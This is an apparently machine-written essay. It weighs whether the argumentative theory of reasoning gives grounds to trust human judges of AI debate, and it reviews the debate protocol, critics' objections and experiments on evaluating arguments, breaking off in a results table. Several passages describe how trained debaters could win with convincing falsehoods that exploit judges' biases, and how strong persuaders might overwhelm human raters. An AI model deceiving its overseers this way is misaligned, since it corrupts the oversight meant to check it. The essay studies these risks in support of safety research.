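# The argumentative theory of reasoning as a reason to trust human judges of AI debate

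## AI debate and the argument from human psychology

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method at OpenAI as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check directly. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, and debate remains an active line of work on it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, survey the theoretical papers, the tests with human and machine judges, and the recent attempts to train models by debate, and describe the test results as mixed.

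The judge in an AI debate can be a person or a weaker AI system. With a human judge, the method depends on how well people assess arguments, and psychologists have documented for decades how badly people reason. Some researchers are hopeful anyway, partly because of a theory from evolutionary psychology that people reason poorly alone but are good at assessing the arguments of others. Whether that theory gives a reason to trust human judges of AI debates depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

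### How the game works

Irving and his co-authors started from the question of what a person can usefully tell a machine about its work. On easy tasks the person can show the machine what to do. On harder ones the person cannot do the task but knows good work on seeing it. Irving's example, in the Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), is gymnastics: he is bad at it, but he can tell a graceful flip from a clumsy one. Then there are tasks where an answer looks fine and contains a flaw that the person will miss. A second machine could point the flaw out, but its criticism might be misleading too, and then someone has to criticise the criticism. Debate turns this regress into a contest with fixed rules:

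1. Both AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each system maximises its own probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whichever side "said the most useful true thing". The two systems may choose the same answer, and neither has to lie. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign one side the right answer and the other a wrong one, to test whether honesty wins.

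The debaters learn by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go and chess programs, in which a system improves by playing against itself. Since human time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the person in most rounds. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer. The debates are mainly meant to shape the answers the system gives without an opponent, so any systematic mistake in the judge's verdicts also becomes part of the training.

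In AI research, "debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. Only the version with a judge raises the question of whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

The rules reward a debater only for winning the verdict, not directly for telling the truth. To connect winning with truth, Irving and colleagues rely on a conjecture they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they expect both sides to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. They add that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

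Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate how debate is meant to work with a personal assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. A person who could already rank the two reliably would need no further debate. Otherwise, Red objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and Red has no further answer and loses. The judge's view may change at each step, as Bali sounds better at first, then impossible, then possible again. The judge may have known nothing about passport services beforehand. In another version, Red objects that Bali is too hot, Blue answers that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Red points out that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Blue wins by pointing out that it is January.

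Neither exchange covers the cost of the flights, the jet lag or the beaches. Irving and Askell accept these omissions because each debater is supposed to know which objections have the best chance. If Red is a good debater and chose the passport objection, its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too. The full case for Bali is a tree of every possible point and counterpoint, too large to show anyone, and the debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner of one game is probably the better player. For the same reason, they forbid debaters from changing position halfway. If Red answers the case for Bali by proposing Hawaii, Red should lose for conceding that Alaska was wrong. This rule would be strange in a conversation, where people are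 supposed to learn from one another, and it makes sense only if both debaters are strong and well matched. Irving and Askell note that when debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win, important ones never come up and the answers get worse.

The claim that one path is enough has a mathematical version. Replace the human judge with a procedure *H* that runs quickly (in polynomial time) and outputs true or false. Alone, *H* can settle only easy questions. If one debater may offer a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, the system can settle any question of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true", a class called NP. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true". Each extra move adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that when the number of moves grows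 polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is vastly larger than the set of problems *H* could solve alone.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some large limit. Alice states the total and also the total for the lower half of the range. If her overall figure is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about thirty rounds, and the judge does some addition and one primality test. In this example, the judge never gets the final step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, and it is weakest when the judge is human.

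"AI safety via debate" also reports one experiment, which involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and with randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. The program arguing for the false digit could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. Any debate needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. If two debaters see a coin land and the judge never does, nothing they say can help the judge determine which side came up.

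### What the judge has to be able to do

Irving and Askell give a reason for hoping that people can judge AI debates. A strong enough judge could follow arguments they could never have come up with, checking whether the arguments are consistent with one another and with facts the judge can look up. The judge need not be perfect. A biased judge who will drop the bias once a debater exposes it could still reach the right verdict, and so could a judge who can check facts but does not know which ones to check. In the interview, Irving says that in his own tasks recognising a good answer is much easier than finding one, and that debate assumes judging is easier than debating. If it is not, he points out, the approach is circular, because one would need to train a judge of human quality before one could safely train the debaters. He called this concern unresolved.

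The same paper describes how debate could go wrong. A judge who welcomes any statement that flatters a prejudice will reward debaters for making such statements. A judge with strong confirmation bias may accept a misleading source and then refuse the argument that exposes it. The best strategy against such a judge is a convincing falsehood, and debaters would learn to use it in training. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier that would remove the biases and extend the reasoning of judges above some threshold of ability, but magnify the weaknesses of judges below it.

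Irving and Askell offer this threshold as an intuition and list ways it could fail: the zone between good and bad judges might be very wide, or the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They do not claim to know which side of it people are on. The 2018 paper had already raised this worry under the heading of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, it is not obvious that any reply will change the judge's mind.

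Their informal trials suggest how ordinary the obstacles can be. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question from that field in front of a layperson, with one of them lying. The layperson chose the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. A couple of trials among colleagues prove little about people in general, but they do show that following an argument includes steps that are easy to take for granted, such as understanding the question.

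Whether people are good enough judges is still an open question in current plans for debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what one would need in order to argue that a system trained through debate is safe. The requirements include "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

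### The argument from the evolution of reasoning

Irving and Askell's hope rests on people being better at following arguments than at finding them. The argumentative theory of reasoning may explain why people would be good at following them. In *Why do humans reason?*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce reasons that convince others and to evaluate the reasons others give. They expect people to have a myside bias, finding support for what they already believe and overlooking what counts against it, because a speaker who wants to persuade does best to look for arguments on one side. They also expect people to be considerably more discerning about other people's arguments, since a listener who accepted everything would be easy to cheat.

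Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, brought this theory into the discussion of AI debate in January 2021 with his post *Why I'm excited about Debate*. He had first thought the method impractical because human debates do not reliably lead to the truth. A comparison with Go helped change his mind. He argues that human debaters are not strong enough for one line of argument to represent the whole tree of possible arguments, so a fairer comparison would be a debate in which each side could consult a large team of experts before every statement.

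Ngo's other reason was evolutionary. He finds it reasonably compelling that explicit reasoning evolved primarily to win arguments rather than to discover how the world is. If selection favoured some familiar human errors, such as overconfidence in one's own claims, they are not necessarily signs that reasoning is a weak tool, and people have managed to reason about complex scientific subjects in spite of them. So a process that rewards winning can still lead towards truth, and Ngo became more optimistic that AI debate could do so "even if the training incentives aren't quite right".

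As stated, the argument concerns incentives and leaves out the judge. A society of pure persuaders with gullible listeners would have no reason to arrive at working science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made a related objection in the comments, that the ability to recognise good arguments must have come before any advantage in making them. Ngo replied that he meant an adversarial process in which speakers tried to convince and listeners tried to tell more correct arguments from less correct ones. He also added a note to the post, in which he quoted Mercier and Sperber on the evaluation of arguments and said that this evaluation does aim to find out which arguments are right. With that addition, the argument depends mostly on the listener, as AI debate depends mostly on the judge.

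Mercier later stated the connection in a form that suits AI debate even better. In a 2016 review, he attributes the varying success of reasoning to the asymmetry between producing arguments and evaluating them. In his account, the more people disagree, the more evaluation prevails over production, and the better the outcome. AI debate separates the two about as far as possible, since the machines produce all the arguments and the human judge only evaluates them. The judge has no position to defend in public but may still arrive with beliefs.

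Ngo also lowers the standard that debate has to meet. To prevent an existential disaster, he says, reasoning needs to lead to truth only well enough to detect catastrophes, which should be much easier than settling every subtle question. He supports this elsewhere in the post by arguing that harmful actions have verifiable consequences, so debaters could appeal to evidence and predictions as well as words. The qualification is fair, and it spares judges many hard questions. It helps less if the catastrophe would come from a hidden defect in a long technical plan, because the damage would be easy to see afterwards but the argument about it beforehand could be as intricate as any other.

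Ngo made his evolutionary argument in two short paragraphs, without breaking it into steps. To get from Mercier and Sperber's theory to confidence in human judges of AI debates, one needs something like the following:

1. Human reasoning is adapted to exchanging arguments with other people.
2. People evaluate the arguments of others better than they produce their own.
3. This skill in evaluation is why discussion leads people to correct answers.
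4. The skill extends to questions that the judge could not have settled alone.
5. The skill survives debaters whom training has made as persuasive as possible.

Premises 1 to 3 are psychological claims, all of which Mercier and Sperber defend. Researchers can examine them without any AI system by asking people to solve puzzles and assess arguments, alone and in groups. Premise 1 is the hardest to test directly because it concerns the distant past. Mercier and Sperber treat it as a hypothesis that predicts where people will reason well and badly today. AI debate could do without premise 1, since good judges are useful however they came to be good. But it gives us a reason to think that premise 2 describes a general human capacity rather than a quirk of a few laboratory tasks.

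Premises 4 and 5 are extrapolations. The group experiments that Mercier and Sperber rely on most use problems with a demonstrably correct answer, so a listener who hears the right explanation can see that it is right. A layperson who hears two experts disagree about quantum computing cannot check the answer so easily. How far premise 4 follows therefore depends on why premise 3 is true. If groups succeed because their members are good at weighing arguments, there is some reason to expect the same of a judge on an unfamiliar subject. That reason is much weaker if groups succeed because the right answer to such puzzles is easy to check once someone has stated it.

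Premise 5 is in tension with premise 1. The evolutionary account makes it plausible that people judge one another's arguments well, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would judge a much stronger arguer well, because evolution could prepare listeners only for speakers with human skill at persuasion. Yudkowsky objected on these grounds that a strong enough search for sentences people rate highly would eventually break the people doing the rating.

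## Why reasoning might have evolved for exchanging arguments

Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary claim covers only reasoning in a narrow sense, in which someone considers a conclusion together with the reasons for accepting it. People reach most of their conclusions without considering any reasons. They see a face and take it to be angry, or they remember putting their keys in a trouser pocket and look there first. Mercier and Sperber call this intuitive inference. They think that even in reasoning, the judgment that a reason supports a conclusion is itself an intuition. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" convinces most people who look for a reason to believe that they exist, yet philosophers still disagree about what makes it a good argument. On this view, following a long proof means having one such intuition at each step.

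Mercier and Sperber use "function" as biologists do, to mean an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. People run and walk on the same feet, but the flat-footed stance suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is the main function. Mercier and Sperber make a similar case that reasoning suits argument better than anything else people do with it. The usual view, which they trace back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning exists to improve the beliefs and decisions of the person doing it. They reply that reasoning creates new mistakes, and that people who reason about an intuition tend to justify it instead of correcting it. People sometimes catch an error this way, but Mercier and Sperber doubt that these occasional benefits are enough to make up for the disadvantages of having the ability.

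### From deception to argument

Mercier and Sperber's alternative starts from communication, which lasts only if both sides gain from it. If listeners lose by listening, they stop, and then nobody has a reason to speak. Dishonest speakers are a constant threat. Some signals are hard to fake. A deer with large antlers must be strong enough to carry them, and anyone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking. But almost nothing else that people tell one another proves itself true. Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, a set of mental checks for deciding whether to believe what they hear.

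They describe two main checks a listener can make on what a speaker says. The first is to adjust trust to the speaker's competence and good will. Three-year-olds already do this for competence, and the ability to distrust ill-meaning informants develops between the ages of three and six. The second is to check the message for coherence with the listener's existing beliefs, some of which the listener has to call up anyway to understand it. If the message conflicts with them, the listener can reject it, which is safe but loses anything true and useful in it. If the speaker is trustworthy enough, the listener can revise the old beliefs instead.

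Vigilance also makes it harder for honest speakers to convince listeners of true things that they won't accept on trust. A doctor talking about health can mention being a doctor. A speaker without such authority can give an argument, which starts from premises the listener already accepts and shows that accepting them but rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting both. *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier's 2016 review, gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he merely tells her to take line B, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A was not working this morning. She still has to trust him about line A, since an argument reduces how much the listener has to take on trust but rarely removes the need for trust entirely.

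Exchanging arguments lets speakers convince listeners who would not believe them on trust alone, and it lets listeners accept useful messages they would otherwise have rejected. Mercier concludes that arguing would be evolutionarily stable, since those who take part are better off on average.

This holds only if listeners can tell good reasons from bad ones to some degree. If any reason persuaded them, a deceiver could back every lie with one, and listeners would do better to ignore reasons. Speakers would stop giving reasons if they never persuaded anyone. People will keep exchanging arguments as long as sound arguments succeed more often than unsound ones, by enough to make listening worthwhile. This is a modest requirement, but whether listeners meet it depends partly on how skilled the deceivers are.

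### What the theory predicts about speakers and listeners

Mercier and Sperber admit that an evolutionary account like this risks being a "just so story". Archaeologists can hardly find evidence that early human groups argued, although anthropologists have often watched people argue in small traditional societies. The theory therefore has to be tested by its predictions about how people reason today.

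The argumentative theory predicts that speakers will show myside bias, and Mercier adds that they will also be lazy. In another of his examples, Martin wants to rent an apartment in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah could object that hers would be longer, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that the new route goes through unpleasant parts of the city. Martin could prepare answers to all of these, but it takes less effort to wait and see which one she raises. We should therefore expect weak first arguments from people who are used to being answered.

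Listeners should be demanding, but also objective enough to accept a strong argument that goes against their own view or comes from someone they distrust. Otherwise they would lose the benefit that makes listening to arguments worthwhile.

These predictions match much of what psychologists have found, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Mercier and Sperber themselves acknowledge, most of the predictions also follow from other theories. They argue that a single hypothesis accounts for all of them and explains why people have such biases at all.

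### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected to Ngo that recognising good arguments must come before any advantage in making them, and he supported this with a thought experiment. In it, types of argument are numbered from 0 to N in order of increasing sophistication, and one gene variant underlies the ability to recognise each type. Everyone in the tribe already recognises all of these types. Then a mutation allows one person to recognise type N+1.

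The first person with a mutation for recognising a new type of argument gains nothing from it as a speaker, because no one else finds such arguments convincing. Yudkowsky thinks the mutation is a handicap, because people guess what will persuade an audience partly from what they find persuasive themselves, and this person's reactions no longer match the audience's. Producing the new type of argument helps a speaker only after the ability to recognise it has spread, so something other than winning arguments must have favoured recognition at every step. Yudkowsky argues that the problem remains even if people can automatically search for any type of argument they recognise, because the first such person still has no audience that finds the new arguments convincing. He grants that real genetics is far messier than his example but does not think this changes the logic.

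His second reason is that if arguments served only to persuade other people, any arbitrary set of persuasive forms would have worked, and there would be no reason why the arguments that convince humans should also be the kind that help them build a spaceship. He called Ngo's claim "false cynicism".

Ngo agreed about the spaceship and conceded that a drive to win cannot explain why good arguments persuade. In his view, the explanation is that persuaders face critical listeners. He contrasted this view with theories on which reasoning helps individuals find the truth by themselves, and with theories that stress collaboration.

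This account does not explain how the process started. By Yudkowsky's logic, a listener gains nothing from recognising a new type of argument until someone produces it. The check for coherence suggests an answer, although Ngo did not use it. If listeners already compared messages with their own beliefs in order to understand them, they were already sensitive to conflicts between beliefs, and could have seen such a conflict when a speaker first pointed one out. Yudkowsky suggests instead that recognising good arguments was first useful for other purposes, and that persuaders later learned to exploit this ability. Under both accounts, listeners have some ability to tell which arguments are right, which is what matters for AI debate.

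### Arguing to be seen arguing

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article with some two dozen commentaries. In one, Jean-Louis Dessalles accepted that reasoning came out of argument but asked who benefits from arguing. He wrote that natural selection could not have led people to argue for the sake of improving the knowledge they share, because "shared knowledge belongs to the phenotype of no one". He proposed that people argue to display their skill at catching lies and errors, and gain status by it. This would explain why they argue so much about trivial things. He added that the commentators themselves would be less keen to contribute if the journal left out their names.

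The charge doesn't seem to apply to Mercier's later version of the argument, in which each speaker and each listener gains individually. Dessalles may still be right about what motivates many arguments. His version also needs competent listeners, because catching a lie raises someone's status only if onlookers can see that it was a lie.

David Pietraszewski's commentary is more troubling for AI debate. He points out that a message benefits its sender by changing what other people do, which it can do without being accurate. Accuracy matters when a group wants to know which side of the river the bear is on, but on many other matters people agree or disagree to show whom they support. A mind adapted to this can be expected to confuse the quality of an argument with the identity of the person making it, so a judge with such a mind would tend to favour whichever debater seemed to be an ally.

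Karolina Prochownik later made a related suggestion about *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber's 2017 book on the theory, and they answered it in *Replies to Critics* (2019). They agree that people use reasons to show allegiance, but point out that people also do this with plain statements of opinion and religious or political badges. They therefore argue that showing allegiance would not have shaped the particular ability to handle reasons. They expect a speaker's status to affect how much effort listeners make to understand an argument, but listeners who make the same effort should assess it the same way. A mathematical proof, for example, is as convincing from a dishonest person as from an honest one, at least to an audience that can follow it. In a test they cite, the source did not seem to matter when people evaluated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted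 sources, though they call the result preliminary.

They also separate what people think of an argument from what they say about it. An employee may go along with a boss's stupid reason, and a party member may publicly reject an argument that privately troubles them. This distinction defends their theory against cases where people appear to accept bad arguments or reject good ones, but it is less help to AI debate, where the debaters are trained on the judge's verdict. A judge who privately recognised the better argument but voted for the other side would reward the wrong debater.

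### Whether listeners were ever good enough

John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky dispute the claim about listeners. In their view, someone who produces invalid arguments as a speaker will also fail to notice them as a listener, so valid arguments persuade only people who already agree. Because emotional appeals take less effort to make and to follow, they argue, a mutant with a gift for logic would have no advantage over a demagogue.

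Opfer and Sloutsky support this with studies of children. When children who understand that changing something's shape doesn't change its quantity discuss this with children who don't, they usually persuade them. Better reasoning could explain this, but the children who understand are also more confident. Levin and Druyan therefore used science problems on which misconceptions are common, so that the confident children tended to be wrong. The confident children still persuaded peers who reasoned better. In another study, one puppet said there was a sticker in a box and a second puppet said there was none, and nearly all four- and five-year-olds failed to notice the contradiction. Children can tell trustworthy sources from others at three or four, so Opfer and Sloutsky conclude that children do not do this by detecting inconsistent arguments.

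The puppet study only slightly weakens the theory, because Mercier and Sperber treat trust and coherence as separate checks and think arguments matter when trust is not enough. The finding about confidence is harder to dismiss. If listeners who share a misconception follow confident speakers, a debater could win by confidently defending a popular mistake.

Other experiments with children supported the theory better. In one that Mercier describes, two characters said which way a dog had gone. One gave the reason that he had seen it go that way, and the other only repeated the claim after the word "because". Three-year-olds tended to believe the first. The philosopher Cathal O'Madagain objected that a child could take "I've seen him" as a useful fact without treating it as a reason. Mercier and Sperber accept that this is possible, and in 2019 were still working on ways to rule it out. They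 still think that children that young understand arguments, because the children also produce them, and in communication people can usually evaluate something before they can produce it.

O'Madagain argued more broadly that much of human reasoning is a cultural achievement. Advanced mathematics took generations to build, and parents teach children to distrust the argument that everyone else is doing it. Mercier and Sperber agree about producing arguments, which they say takes a lot of feedback to learn, but they do not think people generally need to be taught to evaluate them. In many societies adults seldom justify their requests to children, and the children still learn to tell at least some strong arguments from weak ones. A student who understands a mathematical proof must already have been able to make each inference in it. The student learns from the proof that these inferences, in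 this order, lead to its conclusion.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, an untrained judge of an AI debate could follow an argument on an unfamiliar subject, as long as the debaters broke it into steps the judge could understand. Some subjects may not break down this way, and the evolutionary account doesn't show that they all do.

### Whether reasoning is for thinking after all

Several commentators thought that Mercier and Sperber had underrated private thought. Robert Sternberg imagined two people arguing over whether a threat exists. Both argue compellingly, but the one who is wrong dies. He concluded that being right helps people survive, so reasoning is unlikely to have evolved for persuasion. Mercier and Sperber replied that reasoning is for evaluating arguments as well as for convincing people, and therefore does serve knowledge. They also hold that intuition guides the vast majority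 of human actions, so people can notice a threat without reasoning.

Jonathan Evans was willing to accept that reasoning evolved for argument, but pointed out that a trait that evolved for one purpose can take on another, which biologists call exaptation. He gave the example that politicians since 1945 have not used nuclear weapons against their enemies, presumably because they can imagine the result. Mercier and Sperber reply that imagining future situations may be a separate mental mechanism from reasoning. That reply depends heavily on their narrow definition of reasoning.

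Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran drew another alternative from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which people first learn to discuss things aloud and then learn to do it silently. Reasoning would then have the form of a conversation, but its purpose would be to reach conclusions. They also pointed out that if reasoning were for persuasion, discussion should make people quicker at defending what they already believe, yet in group experiments people often change their minds and find the right answer. They conceded that the tendency to look for confirmation fits Mercier and Sperber's theory better than their own.

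Fair evaluation resolves the tension, as it did with Yudkowsky's objection. The theory can explain how a group of biased speakers reaches the truth only if those same people judge arguments fairly when they listen. In the 2019 replies, Mercier and Sperber say that evidence of a deep bias against challenging reasons would count against their hypotheses, and they acknowledge that many researchers do not share their view that people can assess such reasons objectively. They would also consider the theory weakened if myside bias turned out to be widespread in the mind rather than specific to reasoning, or if people with the right answer were often unable to explain it to the others.

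### What AI debate needs from the theory

Mercier and Sperber's main evidence that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments is that this function fits the way people reason today, and skilled evaluation of arguments is a large part of that fit. Someone who doubts that people are good evaluators therefore has little reason to accept the evolutionary claim. This makes it difficult to use premise 1, that reasoning is adapted to exchanging arguments, as independent support for premise 2, that people evaluate arguments better than they produce them.

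AI debate does not depend on premise 1, because researchers can measure how well people evaluate arguments now. If judges do badly, an account of how reasoning evolved would not be a reason to trust them.

The origin of reasoning matters for guessing how judges will do in untested conditions. Mercier and Sperber say that adaptations generally work best on the task they evolved for, which for reasoning is conversation between people. A listener in conversation often knows the speaker, shares much of the speaker's background knowledge and can interrupt. In an AI debate, the judge has little evidence for checking the speaker, because the two debaters may be copies of one system with no separate records to compare. The judge can check a false claim for coherence only if it conflicts with relevant beliefs the judge already holds, and debate is meant for subjects on which the judge has few. Human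 speakers also tend to offer the first argument that comes to mind, whereas training encourages an AI debater to look for the most effective one.

Mercier and Sperber argue that the mechanism for judging arguments handles only the relation between reasons and conclusions, but that those reasons and conclusions can concern anything. Someone who can see that a conclusion does not follow in a quarrel about apartments may therefore see the same problem in a subject that did not exist when the ability evolved. This gives some support to the hope that judges can go beyond familiar topics, as long as they can grasp each step.

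The argumentative theory doesn't support the hope that human judges can withstand much stronger persuaders. Yudkowsky expects that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad roughly matches the persuasion they faced in the ancestral environment, where politicians exploited their listeners and listeners adapted over a long period. Ngo said he agreed, and that this was one reason he valued debate, which he hopes will let people reliably judge more complex arguments than they could alone. He expects debate to fail eventually and hopes it will have helped researchers find a better method by then, though he has no strong intuition about whether that hope is justified.

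## Whether people evaluate arguments better than they produce them

Premise 2 is that people evaluate the arguments of others better than they produce their own. "Better" can mean that people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own, that they are good at discrimination (telling sound arguments from unsound ones), or that they are right more often after reading an argument than after working on the question alone.

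People could do well by one of these measures and badly by the others. Someone who rejects everything a rival writes is strict but cannot say which of the rival's arguments are sound. A reader who believes everything a well-informed author writes will be right more often afterwards without having evaluated anything. The judge in an AI debate needs discrimination, because the two speakers contradict each other and the judge cannot choose between them by suspecting both or trusting both.

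### Strictness and discrimination

Psychologists separate strictness from discrimination with signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar. Suppose a judge reads a pile of arguments and accepts or rejects each one. The hit rate is the share of sound arguments the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unsound arguments the judge accepts. The measure of discrimination is

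d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, counted in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often has a d′ of zero, however many that is.

Suppose there are two judges, both invented for illustration. The lenient one accepts 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. The strict one accepts 60% of sound arguments and 22% of unsound ones. Since z(90%) is 1.28, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(22%) is −0.77, both judges have a d′ of about 1.03. They are therefore equally good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, although the strict judge may look like the more critical thinker. The lenient judge errs mostly by accepting unsound arguments, and the strict judge by rejecting sound ones.

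A debate judge instead has to choose between two arguments. If one side defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, a judge who finds both cases weak must still pick the stronger, so being equally strict towards both sides doesn't affect the choice. In the standard model, the judge's impression of an argument's strength varies randomly around an average, which is higher for sound arguments. The judge then picks the right side with probability Φ(d′/√2). Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a distance back into a proportion, and the √2 is there because two impressions vary instead of one. For a d′ of 1.03, this gives about 77% correct choices for both the lenient and the strict judge.

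A judge's strictness does not cancel out if the judge is harder on one side than the other, which may well happen when the judge already believes one of the answers.

### When people meet their own arguments as someone else's

Researchers had usually compared how people produce and evaluate arguments across separate experiments, so the arguments people evaluated were not the ones they had produced. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) instead had people unknowingly evaluate their own arguments, written a few minutes earlier.

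The researchers recruited 237 participants in the United States through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. The participants first worked through five syllogisms, short logic problems about what follows from general statements, each with one statement left unstated. They chose among five answers to each problem and explained their choice. Then they saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and with an answer and explanation from "another participant", and they could change their minds. For four of the problems, the researchers had written the explanation. It defended the right answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right.

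On the remaining problem, the researchers told participants that they had earlier given a different answer, and presented each participant's real answer and explanation as another person's. This relied on choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when someone switches a choice they have made. In an earlier experiment, Hall, Johansson and a colleague secretly reversed some of the moral opinions that people had just given. More than half of the participants missed a switch, and they often gave detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had first said.

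After the syllogism experiment, the researchers described the swap to participants, and 53% said they had noticed it. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis, because someone who recognises an argument as their own is no longer evaluating a stranger's. Only 32% of them could identify which problem the swap involved, so the exclusion probably removed some people whom the swap had fooled.

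Of the 108 people who remained, 56% rejected the argument they had written themselves and kept the answer the researchers had attributed to them. The rejection rate was 66% among those whose original answer was wrong and 41% among those whose original answer was right.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 174 new participants to check what people do while producing an argument. They asked for a fast, intuitive answer, then for a justification with a chance to change the answer, and then made the swap. This time 46% said they had noticed the swap, which left 86 people in the analysis. Of these, 58% rejected their own argument when they took it for someone else's. The rate was 69% among those who had been wrong and 43% among those who had been right.

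Writing the justification had not helped these people. On this problem, 24% of those whose intuitive answer was right abandoned it while justifying it, as did 20% of those whose intuitive answer was wrong. Trouche and colleagues call the whole pattern selective laziness, meaning that people accept almost any argument for a conclusion they already hold but examine arguments for other conclusions more closely.

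These results support the claim about strictness, since people rejected arguments that they had found good enough to give. But some of that strictness may come from a desire to be consistent. The researchers had told participants that they themselves had earlier chosen a different answer, and people might defend that answer however good the argument against it was.

People rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, which loyalty alone would not explain, so the difference is evidence that they could tell the two apart. The researchers did not compute d′, a measure of this discrimination, but it can be calculated from their counts. If an argument for a right answer counts as sound, people in the first experiment accepted 59% of sound and 34% of unsound arguments, which gives a d′ of about 0.63. The second experiment gives about 0.68. A judge with that much discrimination would choose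 the right side of a debate about two times in three. For the stage at which people justified their intuitions, the same calculation gives a d′ slightly below zero if a kept answer counts as an accepted argument. These figures are rough because the samples are small and the sound and unsound arguments came from different people. Still, the same people on the same problem showed no discrimination when justifying their own intuitions and some when they believed the argument was someone else's.

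Participants also answered the swapped problem correctly more often after evaluating the argument than on their own. Accuracy rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. But on their own they had chosen among five answers, and in the last phase they chose between two, one of which was always right. Guessing between those two would have produced 50% accuracy, so nearly half of the improvement could have come from the shorter list.

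Excluding the people who noticed the swap makes the results harder to generalise. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The analysis therefore overrepresents people who had found the problem difficult. Those who noticed might have discriminated better than the rest, or they might have remembered what they wrote. On most of the other four problems, which had no swap, both groups were more likely to reject arguments for wrong answers than arguments for right ones, so the exclusion probably did not create the effect.

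Selective laziness depends on whether people agree with the conclusion, and only indirectly on who produced the argument. Trouche and colleagues point out that people are also careless about other people's arguments when they like the conclusions. In their experiments, every evaluator had just been told that they held the opposite view. A debate judge who knows nothing about the subject has no opposing view to prompt a close look at either side's argument, so the opposing debater has to supply the disagreement.

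### Choosing the better of two explanations

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) came closer to the debate judge's task in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* by having raters choose between two pieces of reasoning. The work was part of a US intelligence programme meant to help analysts write better-reasoned reports. Teams of five to 21 people solved 17 very different problems and wrote an explanation for each answer, producing 279 explanations averaging 162 words. Raters then read a problem and two explanations and chose the one that justified its answer better, without being told which answer was right.

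The 218 novice raters, also from Mechanical Turk, chose the explanation with the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time. The six experts, who all had or were completing a postgraduate degree in logic or the psychology of reasoning, did so 74.4% of the time on nine selected problems. In an analysis of only those nine problems, the experts chose the more accurate explanation 76% of the time and the novices 66%. By the formula above, these rates correspond to d′ values of about 1.0 and 0.6, close to those from the syllogism experiments.

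The averages hide large differences between problems. On the nine that both groups judged, the shares of choices that went to the more accurate answer were:

| Problem | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzle | 98% | 93% |
| Criticising an argument | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 77% | 92% |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 86% |
| Reading comprehension | 69% | 87% |
| Identifying an object | 65% | 90% |
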